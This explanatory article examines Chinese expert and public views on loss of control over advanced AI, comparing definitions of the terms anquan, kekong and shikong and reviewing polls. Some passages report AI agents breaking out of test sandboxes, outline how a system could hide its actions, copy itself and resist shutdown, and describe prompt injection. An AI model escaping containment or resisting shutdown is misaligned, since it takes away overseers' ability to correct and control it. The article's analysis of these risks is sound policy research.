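# Chinese public and expert opinion on loss of control over advanced AI

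## The question and the people who speak on it in China

Loss of control over AI is the possibility that advanced AI systems will act outside human control and that people cannot readily regain it. Scientists, companies and governments in many countries disagree widely about how likely this is. China and the United States lead the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), so what people in China believe about the risk affects what anyone can do about it.

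Chinese opinion also serves as a premise in American arguments. In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson describes an argument he often hears. The United States must slow down before someone builds a machine intelligence that escapes human control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China will not, so the United States cannot. Whether China would slow down depends on what Chinese officials, scientists and companies think and would agree to. Thompson adds that very intelligent people in and around the AI industry have defended American strategy on this ground moments after admitting they were not experts on China.

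### What loss of control means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. This definition is the best starting point, and Chinese experts contributed to it. China was among the more than 30 countries and international organisations that nominated members of the report's expert advisory panel, and two Tsinghua University scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were senior advisers.

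Both halves of the definition must be met. If a system ignores its instructions for an hour and an engineer then shuts it down, it has misbehaved, but nobody has lost control of it in this sense. Bengio and colleagues think loss of control would require three conditions at once. The system must be able to hide what it is doing, carry out long plans by itself, and keep running when people try to stop it. It must also have a tendency to use those abilities against human control, perhaps because its training gave it goals that conflict with its developers' intentions (researchers call this misalignment). And someone must have deployed it where it can do damage, for example with access to cloud computing or a power grid. Loss of control can also be passive, when people hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose control even though no system resists them.

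Some experts find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible. Others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not enough to make loss of control possible. That July, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) from the American company OpenAI broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got round a testing sandbox of the British AI Security Institute. Both accounts describe systems getting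 past barriers built to contain them, but neither describes control that people could not regain, so neither case meets the definition of loss of control.

Three other kinds of harm are easy to confuse with loss of control, and an example of each helps.

- **Loss of control:** a system copies itself onto outside servers, conceals the copies and goes on working after its developer has tried to shut it down.
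- **Misuse:** someone with no training in hacking types an order in everyday language, and an AI tool carries out the cyberattack.
- **Accident:** a factory robot misreads what its camera shows and injures a worker.
- **Social effects:** an office buys software that does its clerks' work, and the clerks lose their jobs.

In misuse, the system does what it is told by someone who wants to cause harm. Nobody wants the accident, but people can still switch the robot off and repair it. The office software works as its makers intended, but its adoption causes problems for other people.

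These categories overlap slightly. A person could order a system to undermine human control, which would be both misuse and loss of control, and passive loss of control overlaps with social effects. Classifications also differ. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), splits it between two categories: a model refusing instructions or deceiving its testers is a risk inherent in the technology, while escape from human control is a secondary risk, grouped with AI's effects on social structure and ethics. Someone in China who expresses worry about "AI risk" could therefore mean any of several risks, and the Chinese vocabulary makes it harder to find out which.

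Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do most of the intellectual work that humans do. Bengio and colleagues define it more strictly, as AI that matches or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps to build more capable AI, which then does the same. Gao Wen, who directs a major Chinese AI laboratory, connected the three ideas in a 2021 paper with several co-authors. According to Sheehan's summary in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), they argued that an AGI might improve itself repeatedly until it far exceeded human abilities, and that without sufficient countermeasures the default result would be catastrophic.

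Takeover is the extreme form of loss of control, in which AI systems gain decisive power over humans. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control and existential risk overlap only partly. A group that used AI to design a pathogen might threaten humanity's survival even if the AI stayed under human control, and an AI system outside human control might wreck a country's banks without harming humanity's long-term prospects. A person can therefore take loss of control seriously and still think talk of extinction is exaggerated.

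### Who speaks

The leadership of the Chinese Communist Party, headed by President Xi Jinping, has authority over China's AI policy. That policy has had two competing aims, control and growth, since top leaders began to pay close attention to AI in 2017. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) found that the balance between these aims shifts with the country's view of its technological strength and economic position. Leaders speak about AI in short set phrases, such as Xi's call in July 2026 for AI to remain under human control, and leave others to work out what those phrases require.

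Much of that work falls to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which began as an internet regulator and now also leads on AI. Its first AI rules covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and were aimed largely at politically sensitive content. The CAC also guides the standards committee TC260, which *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the country's most influential AI standards body. TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. According to the official news agency Xinhua's release notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a CAC data and technology centre, research institutes and companies for the third version. The text is therefore negotiated and doesn't show any one person's opinion. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor of law, explained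 on state television that the framework is guidance rather than law, but that regulators can judge companies against it (CCTV News, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

Think tanks and laboratories with ties to the state sit between the ministries and the universities. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) belongs to the industry ministry. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has government backing. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is also state-affiliated and publishes a lot of technical safety research. All three test models for problems ranging from output that harms China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. In February 2025 they joined Tsinghua and others in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025),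 in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, concluded that the association's main job was to represent China abroad and that it showed few signs of testing models itself.

Scientists matter more in China's AI policy discussion than American debates, which technology executives often dominate, might suggest. In China, as Sheehan observed, business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate, and academics fill the government's advisory bodies. Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, has warned publicly about extreme risks for years. Gao has led one of the study sessions on AI that the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, holds for its members. Their standing makes their views worth knowing even where few colleagues share them.

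Company leaders say less, although their companies build the systems and see their behaviour first. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of the telecoms and chip company Huawei, wondered in 2026 whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the kind of risk American firms were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to feel it too. Huawei stands to gain from faster development, which is a reason to treat his remark with caution. Thorbecke paired the remark with a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, co-written by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, which bluntly warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be untrustworthy.

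The public has the fewest ways to make itself heard, but officials do pay attention to it. Fear of losing work to AI has risen sharply among ordinary people and policy specialists over two years, and Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that the Party is now worried about this fear. Whether ordinary people also fear losing control of AI is a separate question, and only polls can begin to answer it.

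Some organisations carry ideas between China and the rest of the world. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, promotes AI safety, tracks Chinese policy and tests models. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring leading Chinese and foreign scientists together to sign joint statements. Foreign readers often learn about Chinese opinion through these channels, so what they see has been selected by people who already think the risk deserves attention.

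### Four kinds of evidence

People in China disagree about AI in public, even though nobody runs for office against the party's AI policy and the party owns or supervises the main news outlets. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* collects complaints, including that the technology is overhyped, that its deployment lacks coordination and that it will hurt workers. People can also disagree by explaining an official text differently. In July 2024 a major party document called, in a single clause, for a system to oversee AI safety. An official explainer then covered jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an opinion article in the *People's Daily*, the party's own newspaper, cited the dangers of large models. Speakers at every level have to consider how a statement might harm them, and some censor themselves by withholding or altering their views. The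 form in which an opinion reaches the outside world therefore matters a great deal.

Polls record what ordinary people will tell a stranger in reply to a question somebody else worded. They are the only way to learn how common a worry is, but they work only if the sample resembles the population and people feel free to answer. Unlike a poll, a professor's speech gives reasons, and they come from someone who knows the subject and whom officials may listen to. But it is one person's view, and hearing only one speech can give the wrong idea of what Chinese experts think. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for an urgent shift of research towards safety.

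Commentary in state media is good evidence of what message editors consider acceptable or useful at the time, sometimes for foreign readers in particular, but not of what anyone privately believes. A leader's speech carries a different weight because lower officials have to act on it or at least repeat it. In 2021 an expert committee under the science ministry wrote that AI should always be under human control. Two years later Xi made this the leadership's principle too, using nearly the same words in a document on global AI governance. Leaders also speak for diplomatic effect. China signed the declaration on frontier risks at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, and Sheehan pointed out that signing also protected China's place in international talks, whatever its leaders believed.

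Two texts published in the same week of September 2026 show how much these kinds of evidence can differ. On 14 September TC260 released its new framework. Its drafters wrote in the preface that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control. Two days later the state-run *Global Times* published *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi 2026), which quoted Chinese experts who saw the containment of China behind both American calls to slow AI down and American refusals to do so. The two texts are compatible, since someone can believe that AI may escape control and also that a slowdown proposed in California would serve American interests. In November *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2026) described a third position. Alongside the official pushback,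 people in Chinese technology and policy circles were sceptical of calls for a slowdown but did not reject them, and many Americans reacted in much the same way.

One person's opinion can also appear in several kinds of source. After TC260 published the second version of its framework in 2025, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote a commentary praising its new emphasis on keeping AI under human control. The CAC put the commentary on its website, and the state-run newspaper China Daily reported it. Counting these as a scientist's opinion, a regulator's statement and a press report would make one man's article look like agreement among three sources.

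## What the Chinese words for safety, control and loss of control mean

Most Chinese statements about the dangers of AI rely on three words: *anquan* (安全), safety or security; *kekong* (可控), controllable; and *shikong* (失控), loss of control. Each has a broader meaning than its usual English translation, so readers who see only the translation can mistake a sentence about censorship for one about rogue AI, or vice versa.

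### Anquan

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to put more weight on national security and crime. The change is hard to express in Chinese, because *anquan* is the usual translation of both "safety" and "security". Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, takes the renaming as a sign that Chinese engineers need a second word. For Zhao, who works on cybersecurity at Wuhan University, safety is about whether a system will harm its surroundings, and security is about whether threats in the surroundings will harm the system. A self-driving car that fails to recognise a pedestrian has a safety problem. If a hacker has altered its software, the car has a security problem and may soon have a safety problem too.

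Using *anquan* for both safety and security can hide a danger from reviewers. Suppose a carmaker argues that its car is safe because it has a countermeasure for every hazard it has identified. The argument would fail if an attacker got past the checks on software updates and changed how the car perceives the road. Zhao worries that reviewers who read only of an "*anquan* problem" will ask for a better list of hazards and never ask how the company protects its updates. In Zhao's view, Chinese researchers know the difference but have to explain it every time. Zhao would keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保), a word for guarding people and premises, for security. This is one researcher's proposal, and Zhao admits that the old usage is fixed in laws, standards and textbooks.

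English translations of *anquan* also lose its political meanings. According to *Security*, Hellström's entry in the Decoding China dictionary, national *anquan* in party usage ultimately means the security of Communist Party rule, and it extends to the economy, culture, information and social stability. In everyday speech, the word often brings crime to mind. Nyman, who studies Chinese security politics, writes that it blends security, safety and even stability, and that this affects how people in China understand security. "AI safety" makes an English reader think of engineers worried about a machine, and "AI security" of hackers and spies, but neither phrase suggests public order.

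The title of one draft national standard for generative AI contains *anquan* twice. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) rendered it first as "cybersecurity" and then as "safety" in their English version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Both choices are reasonable, but the translators explain that the draft is mainly about content the Chinese Communist Party objects to, from pornography and hate speech to criticism of its monopoly on power. A related standard from TC260, also translated by CSET, lists algorithmic bias, copyright and answers about Chinese history among its "safety" risks, and requires a check on the hardware supply chain. "Security" would have been just as good a translation, and *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) refers to TC260's rules of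 that year as "AI Security Requirements".

The ambiguity has caused a dispute about how close Chinese and Western thinking are. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought strongly resembled foreign developers' ideas about preventing catastrophe. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes this. Ten of the 17 companies had also contributed to the CAC's standards for generative AI, which list 31 main *anquan* risks and put violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Given this overlap, the signatories probably had political content in mind, but they may also have had other risks in mind, since a company can filter what its chatbot writes about Taiwan and also test whether the chatbot deceives people.

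The usual meaning of *anquan* may also be shifting. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Triolo wrote that the word had mostly referred to public safety and social stability, with less attention to loss of control, but that this was beginning to change. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators still described the working definition as security and information control. Both accounts rest on conversations in Shanghai around the same conference, and they may differ only because Triolo paid most attention to research institutions and Graylin to regulators and companies.

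*Anquan* occurs 196 times in the Chinese policy texts that *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares with American and European ones, and it is linked to more of the other key terms than even "artificial intelligence" is. The word is clearly central to these texts, but the count doesn't show which sense is meant, because the study's table glosses it simply as "safety" and combines all its senses.

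### Kekong

Controllability appears throughout Chinese AI policy, but officials want to control widely different things. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies made this point in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 World AI Conference, giving political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology as examples. A fourth sense, human control of a system's behaviour, is the closest to what English-speaking researchers mean by controlling AI.

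The political sense concerns what a model writes. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reproduces the definition of "safety guardrails" from TC260's second AI Safety Governance Framework, also from 2025. These are filters that check a model's input and block unwanted output to keep the generated content controllable, compliant and safe. A model is controllable in this sense if it stays within whatever limits its operator and the state have set.

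The same guardrails are also meant to stop data leaks and prompt injection, so the definition covers cybersecurity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that in a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a website or database, and an AI agent that reads them acts against its user's wishes. The agent is obeying the attacker rather than pursuing a goal of its own, so control in the cybersecurity sense means keeping attackers out.

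The idea of relying on domestic technology is older. A 2006 State Council plan warned that China could not buy real core technologies in areas vital to its economy and security. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Safeguard Technological Security* explains that the planners thought China needed home-grown technology to have sovereign control over its economic development. According to Brookings' *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021), Xi has since argued that China should adopt foreign technology only if it is "controllable". This fear concerns foreign governments and suppliers, and would apply equally to technology without AI, such as a telephone exchange.

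The sense of human control over AI's behaviour often appears right beside the domestic sense. In a 2026 speech largely about self-reliance, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said that AI must remain safe and controllable (*anquan kekong*). Digital Watch's *China pushes AI self-reliance while expanding global cooperation* reports that he tied this to oversight that would keep the technology under human control. *Anquan kekong* is a standard phrase, and both of its words are ambiguous on their own.

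An AI system can be controllable in some of these four senses but not others. A Chinese company might train a model on Chinese chips, protect it well against hackers and filter every politically sensitive answer, and the model might still deceive the engineers who test it. An American model that reliably did what its Chinese user asked would be under human command, but the user's government could still object that a foreign company might withdraw it. So whether a Chinese official's promise of controllable AI is about rogue systems depends on which risk the official has in mind.

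### Shikong

Chinese literature has no established definition of *shikong* for AI, according to the Tsinghua glossary, although the term looks more precise because it consists of the characters for "lose" and "control". Li Qiang, a specialist in military law at the China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the text. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) dated it 28 December 2025 and posted it online on 20 January 2026. The glossary series has a diplomatic purpose. At a dialogue in Munich in February 2025, CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each side defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

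Li starts from ordinary Chinese, in which *shikong* is the opposite of control. To control something is to be in charge of it and keep it within bounds, which requires being able to assess it accurately and correct its course. Anything that falls short of control, however control is defined, counts as *shikong*. Li finds two dimensions in the word: the thing itself stops working according to rules or human wishes, and people lose the ability to manage it. Either is enough to meet the working definition, under which an AI system is out of control if it does not operate according to the objectives people intended or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

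That "or" makes the Chinese definition much wider than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which joins its two conditions with "and". Li's definition has no threshold for how long the failure lasts, how bad it is or whether people can reverse it, so read literally, it includes a delivery robot taking a wrong turn.

English usage also varies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording doesn't require the loss to be hard to reverse, so it is quite close to the second half of Li's definition.

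Li also offers two tests from international law, which courts use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains, equips or supports the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular acts in question. Li suggests applying these tests to AI systems instead of armed groups. A developer that trains an agent, runs it and plans its work would probably pass the first test. Few developers would pass the second, because agents are meant to work without someone ordering each step. Under the effective control test, much of what agents do every day is therefore already outside human control.

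Chinese writers often use *shikong* (loss of control) narrowly. In an interview with Pekingnology, Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, sorted AI risks into misuse, loss of control and systemic risk, and called loss of control the most worrying. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a Fudan University report on the ethics of superintelligence, cite a similar scheme from Concordia AI that adds accidents as a fourth category. But the meaning can change within a single document, even one by specialists. Elsewhere in the report, they use *shikong* for something that happens when people use AI as an ordinary tool, and they describe the danger from superintelligence in different terms, as a question of whether humans can keep "overall control".

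### Control as human judgement

A still wider idea of human control is about what happens to people when machines work well. Arcesati wrote that an essay in the party's main theory journal, published just before Xi spoke at the World AI Conference, seemed to lean towards a definition that includes preserving human judgement, subjectivity and power. She gave no title, but her description fits Wen (2026), *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever be a tool of humans"), published in the journal *Qiushi* on 15 July under the pen name Wen Ping.

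Wen asks whether people will give up independent judgement and submit to what algorithms tell them, and whether human work will shrink to labelling data. Wen sees a deeper danger in AI deciding who receives information, resources and opportunities while the public can neither understand nor challenge the decisions. People would then be "data nodes" and no longer the masters of technology. They would lose what Wen calls *zhutixing* (主体性), a person's standing as someone who judges and acts for themselves. Wen draws on Marx's view that machines extend human powers and should not dominate people, and on Confucius's remark that a gentleman is not a vessel, meaning that a person should not be limited to one function.

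Wen argues against people who think algorithms can and should run business and society, and proposes laws, ethics reviews, accountability for companies and better public understanding of AI. The essay describes no machine resisting its makers and never uses the word *shikong*, though it quotes Xi's call for "safe and controllable" technology. It is therefore evidence of a broad view of human mastery over AI, but not evidence that the party has broadened the definition of *shikong*. Arcesati was also careful about this, and wrote only of how things would seem if one took the essay at face value.

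Similar ideas appeared elsewhere in the party press that month. In an interview with People's Daily (2026), Zhu Konglin said that AI must always serve people and never dominate them, and that people must keep making their own moral and value judgements. Two days later Wang (2026), in *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？*, compared thinking to a muscle that weakens if people leave the work to AI. Zhu was answering a question Xi had just raised at the conference about how humans should live with machines that think, so the interview is better evidence of the official theme than of an independent shift in opinion.

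### Four hard cases

The table shows how much these differences matter in particular cases. The *kekong* column gives the kind of control that has failed, and the other columns give the verdict under each definition.

| Case | *Kekong*: what has failed | *Shikong* for Tsinghua CISS | Loss of human mastery for Wen | Loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
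| A chatbot produces banned political content | Control of content | Yes, if the state's intentions count | No | No |
| An agent breaks out of a test environment | Command of behaviour, and cybersecurity | Yes | Not discussed | Only if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible |
| A ministry can no longer work without AI | Reliance on domestic technology, if the supplier is foreign | If officials can't oversee it or intervene | Yes | Set aside as passive loss of control |
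| A chatbot gives out a weapons recipe | Control of content | Yes, as loss of control over knowledge | No | No, this is misuse |

How to classify the chatbot case depends on whose intentions matter, which Li's definition does not specify. China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu recommended none and praised the government's work, while Alibaba's Qwen3 named some programmes but also praised official policy. Sample test questions for the Chinese standards treat efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a threat to national unity. By that measure, Qwen3 was the least controllable of the three, although it was the only one that did what the user asked. The international report's definition excludes the case because Alibaba could change the model or switch it off.

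Chinese and English usage are closest in the case of the escaped agent. When OpenAI's agent got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, it went beyond what its developers intended, which is enough to count as *shikong* in Li's sense. Whether it was a loss of control under the European code would depend on whether OpenAI could still reliably direct the agent or shut it down. The escape was not a loss of control under the international report's stricter definition. A Chinese expert and an American may therefore agree on all the facts of such an incident, even if the Chinese expert calls it *shikong* and the American denies that it was a loss of control.

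The ministry example reverses the pattern. The software does what officials bought it to do, so the first half of Li's definition doesn't apply. The second half applies only if officials can no longer check the system's decisions and overrule them. For Wen this is the central case, because people have stopped judging for themselves. The international report limits its discussion of loss of control to systems that actively undermine control, and it treats over-reliance partly as a risk to human autonomy. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "passively ceding control" in its definition, provided there is no clear path to regaining it. Concern for human judgement is therefore not uniquely Chinese, even if Wen explains it through Marx and Confucius.

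The use of *shikong* most likely to mislead a foreign reader concerns weapons knowledge. TC260's 2025 framework has an entry on *shikong* of knowledge and capabilities relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which Li reproduces under the definition of the term. The entry describes extremists using AI to learn how to make such weapons, so that existing controls on the weapons fail. Xue and the international report would call this misuse. Part of the English definition seems to fit, because nobody can take back the knowledge once it has spread, but the AI system may still obey its operator completely. Elsewhere in the framework, TC260 uses *shikong* for risks that threaten human survival and insists that AI stay under human control. Readers of an English translation therefore have to check whether "loss of control" refers to the AI or to something else, such as weapons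 knowledge.

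## What polls of the Chinese public have found

Polls show that people in China are enthusiastic about AI products, but pollsters have rarely asked them whether they fear losing control of AI. The few surveys that mention loss of control or human extinction have unrepresentative samples, and the latest known one is from March 2024.

Most Chinese polls on AI measure whether people expect more good than harm from it, whether they feel nervous about it, and whether they trust it. Wanting the state to regulate AI and believing that it could escape human control are separate attitudes. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) review survey research, most of it from North America and Europe. They warn that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do.

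### Benefits and trust

The polling company Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries every spring whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. It surveyed 23,532 adults online in 32 countries, including China, between 20 March and 3 April 2026. Malay Mail (2026) reported that 85% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 55% across all countries, 44% in Western Europe and 38% in the United States.

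A similar pair of figures, over 85% for China and under 45% for the United States, often appears in articles about Chinese optimism, including one in the magazine Asterisk. It comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which took it from Ipsos's 2025 survey. The two pairs are from successive Ipsos surveys that asked the same question, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Ipsos gave Stanford the Chinese data for 2025 separately and may not have published them. According to Stanford HAI, the Chinese share had risen by nine points since 2022.

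A separate 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, also online. Vivian Wang cited it in a New York Times article, "Where are China's A.I. Doomers?", which the blog post *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026) quotes. The table compares the Chinese and American answers where both groups answered the same question. Its figures on work are the ones Asterisk gives.

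| Question | Survey | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | Ipsos, 2026 | 85% | 38% |
| AI products and services make me excited | Ipsos, 2026 | 83% | 33% |
| The benefits of AI outweigh its risks | Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | 69% | 35% |
| Willing to trust AI at work | Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | 73% | 52% |
| Intentionally uses AI at work | Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | 88% | 48% |

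These gaps are too wide to be random sampling error, but the samples could still be biased. Ipsos cautions that its respondents in Malaysia and several other countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population, and China is very likely one of those countries. Stanford HAI gives a similar warning about the Melbourne study, but adds that the differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education.

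Chinese adults probably do give more favourable answers than Americans, even allowing for this bias. If the Chinese respondents to Ipsos resembled only half of the country's adults, and the other half were as sceptical as Americans, the national figure would be about 62% instead of 85%, still far above the American 38%. However, a favourable answer may hide anxiety or caution about speaking freely, as the next section discusses.

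The wording also seems to matter. Chinese agreement was 16 points lower when the question weighed benefits against "risks" than when it weighed them against "drawbacks", while American agreement was only three points lower. The surveys differ in year and sample, so the wording may not explain all of the gap. But some people in China who like AI products may become less sure when a pollster mentions risk.

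The gap between the countries on trust is 21 points, much smaller than the gap on benefits. The Melbourne researchers asked employees whether they relied on AI output when making decisions, and whether they were comfortable giving AI the information it needed. These questions cover trust in a tool for a particular job. An accountant who trusts a chatbot to draft a tax memo may still believe that a far more capable system could one day escape human control.

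In 2025 Ipsos asked people whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, a question that bears more directly on loss of control. Overall, 54% did, ranging from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore, but Stanford HAI's chart of the answers has no figure for China. It is therefore unclear whether Chinese respondents who feel relaxed about AI do so because they expect the state to keep it in check.

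### Nervousness and worry

In Stanford HAI's chart of the 2025 Ipsos answers, China and Indonesia rank highest for excitement about AI products. Fewer than half of respondents in each country said these products made them nervous, compared with an average of 52% across all countries. Chinese respondents were therefore less nervous than average, but the minority who were nervous may still be large.

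Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so a respondent can report both. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) mainly found that the two feelings had become almost equally common worldwide, often in the same people. This overlap must be especially common among nervous respondents in China, where only 17% of respondents in 2026 did not say they were excited. At most 17% can therefore have been nervous without also being excited. If 40% were nervous, for example, more than half of them must also have been excited. The excitement figure alone does not show how many people felt both.

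The best evidence of change over time comes from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution. *Cognition and Empowerment* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) reports the academy's surveys of 4,000 people in July 2019 and 5,000 in July 2023. The pollsters chose 20 cities to represent large, medium and small ones, then set quotas so that respondents matched each city's population. This design is more careful than an open online questionnaire, but it covers only urban adults who use the internet, in cities with a combined population of 560 million, about two-fifths of the country.

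Between the two surveys, agreement with the statement "I am optimistic about AI" fell, and agreement with "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale. Both changes appeared among younger and older people and among those with and without a degree. People also became more anxious about failing to keep up with technology, especially those over 35 or without a degree. Yang and Zhang see these changes as a sign that the public has become calmer and more rational about AI. That is possible, but the results are also consistent with the public simply becoming more worried.

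These scores are average answers on a five-point scale, converted to points out of 100, not percentages of people. In 2023 the statement "I worry AI may replace my job" scored about 45. If strong disagreement counts as 0, a neutral answer as 50 and strong agreement as 100, that is slightly on the unworried side of neutral. The same score could come from a mostly neutral public, with 80% neutral and 20% mildly disagreeing, or from a deeply divided one, with 45% strongly agreeing and 55% strongly disagreeing. The job score also predates the sharp rise in fear for jobs over the past two years that Sheehan described.

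These results and the nine-point rise in the Ipsos benefit figure can both be accurate, because the surveys measure different attitudes and overlap only from 2022 to 2023. Someone who starts using AI every day can find it more useful and also notice more ways it could do harm.

When asked about AI harms in 2023, many respondents probably had fraud in mind. That May, police publicised the case of a Fuzhou businessman who lost 4.3 million yuan in ten minutes to swindlers using AI. By July, 49% of respondents said they had followed news about AI telephone and online fraud, more than for any other recent AI story on the list. Fraud is a misuse of AI, so higher scores for worry about "AI harms" are weak evidence of growing fear that AI will escape control.

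### Regulation and a pause

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and several colleagues then ran an anonymous online survey about the letter, and 566 people across China had answered it by 4 April. Zeng also runs the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, whose *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) gives the results.

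About 27% of respondents supported the pause proposed in the letter, and another 6% wanted a six-month pause on research into all large models. Some 31% opposed a pause, and 30% thought it would not work. 91% said an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large model "used in social services", as did 83% of those who opposed a pause.

The question behind the 91% figure was easy to agree with because it mentioned no drawbacks and did not explain what the framework would require. If the Chinese version used *anquan* for "safety", as seems likely, some respondents may have thought of harmful content or leaked data. Respondents' written comments are more informative. Some opponents of a pause wrote that China should respond to the dangers of large models without giving up their development, and others wrote that nobody could really stop developing them. These answers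 show that people can want strict rules for AI and still reject a halt.

Supporters of a pause gave many reasons, including lack of control, unemployment, misuse, and the possibility that AI would enslave or destroy humanity. Zeng and colleagues did not count how many people gave each reason, so the 27% does not measure fear of losing control.

Americans appeared keener on a pause that spring than the Chinese students surveyed in the Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*. The paper cites YouGov figures that put American support at 58–61%, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of Americans were in favour and 25% against. These figures are hard to compare with the Chinese one because almost a third of the Chinese respondents chose the answer that a pause would be ineffective. The gap is narrower among those who took a side,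 with 52% of the Chinese respondents supporting some kind of pause, compared with 67% in the Rethink Priorities estimate.

The sample is a bigger obstacle to comparison. About 92% of the Chinese respondents had already heard of "giant AI models", 85% had used products based on them, and many were AI researchers. The survey is useful evidence of how people familiar with AI reacted to the letter, but not of what the Chinese public thought.

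More recent American polls have no close Chinese equivalent. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Chinese pollsters could ask the same question without using any disputed terms, and the answers would show whether people who are enthusiastic about AI products also want faster development.

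### Losing control

The Paper, a state-backed news outlet in Shanghai, asked the most direct question about loss of control in a March 2024 poll. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) reports that 63% of respondents agreed that continued AI development might lead to loss of control. This may suggest that most people in China take the risk seriously.

Three features of the poll weaken that conclusion. More than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, so the sample was not representative of the population. The pollsters did not make clear what they meant by loss of control, a serious omission if they used a term as broad as *shikong*. The statement was also only that AI "might" lead to it, so someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 90% could both agree. In addition, The Paper did not ask people to weigh the danger against the benefits.

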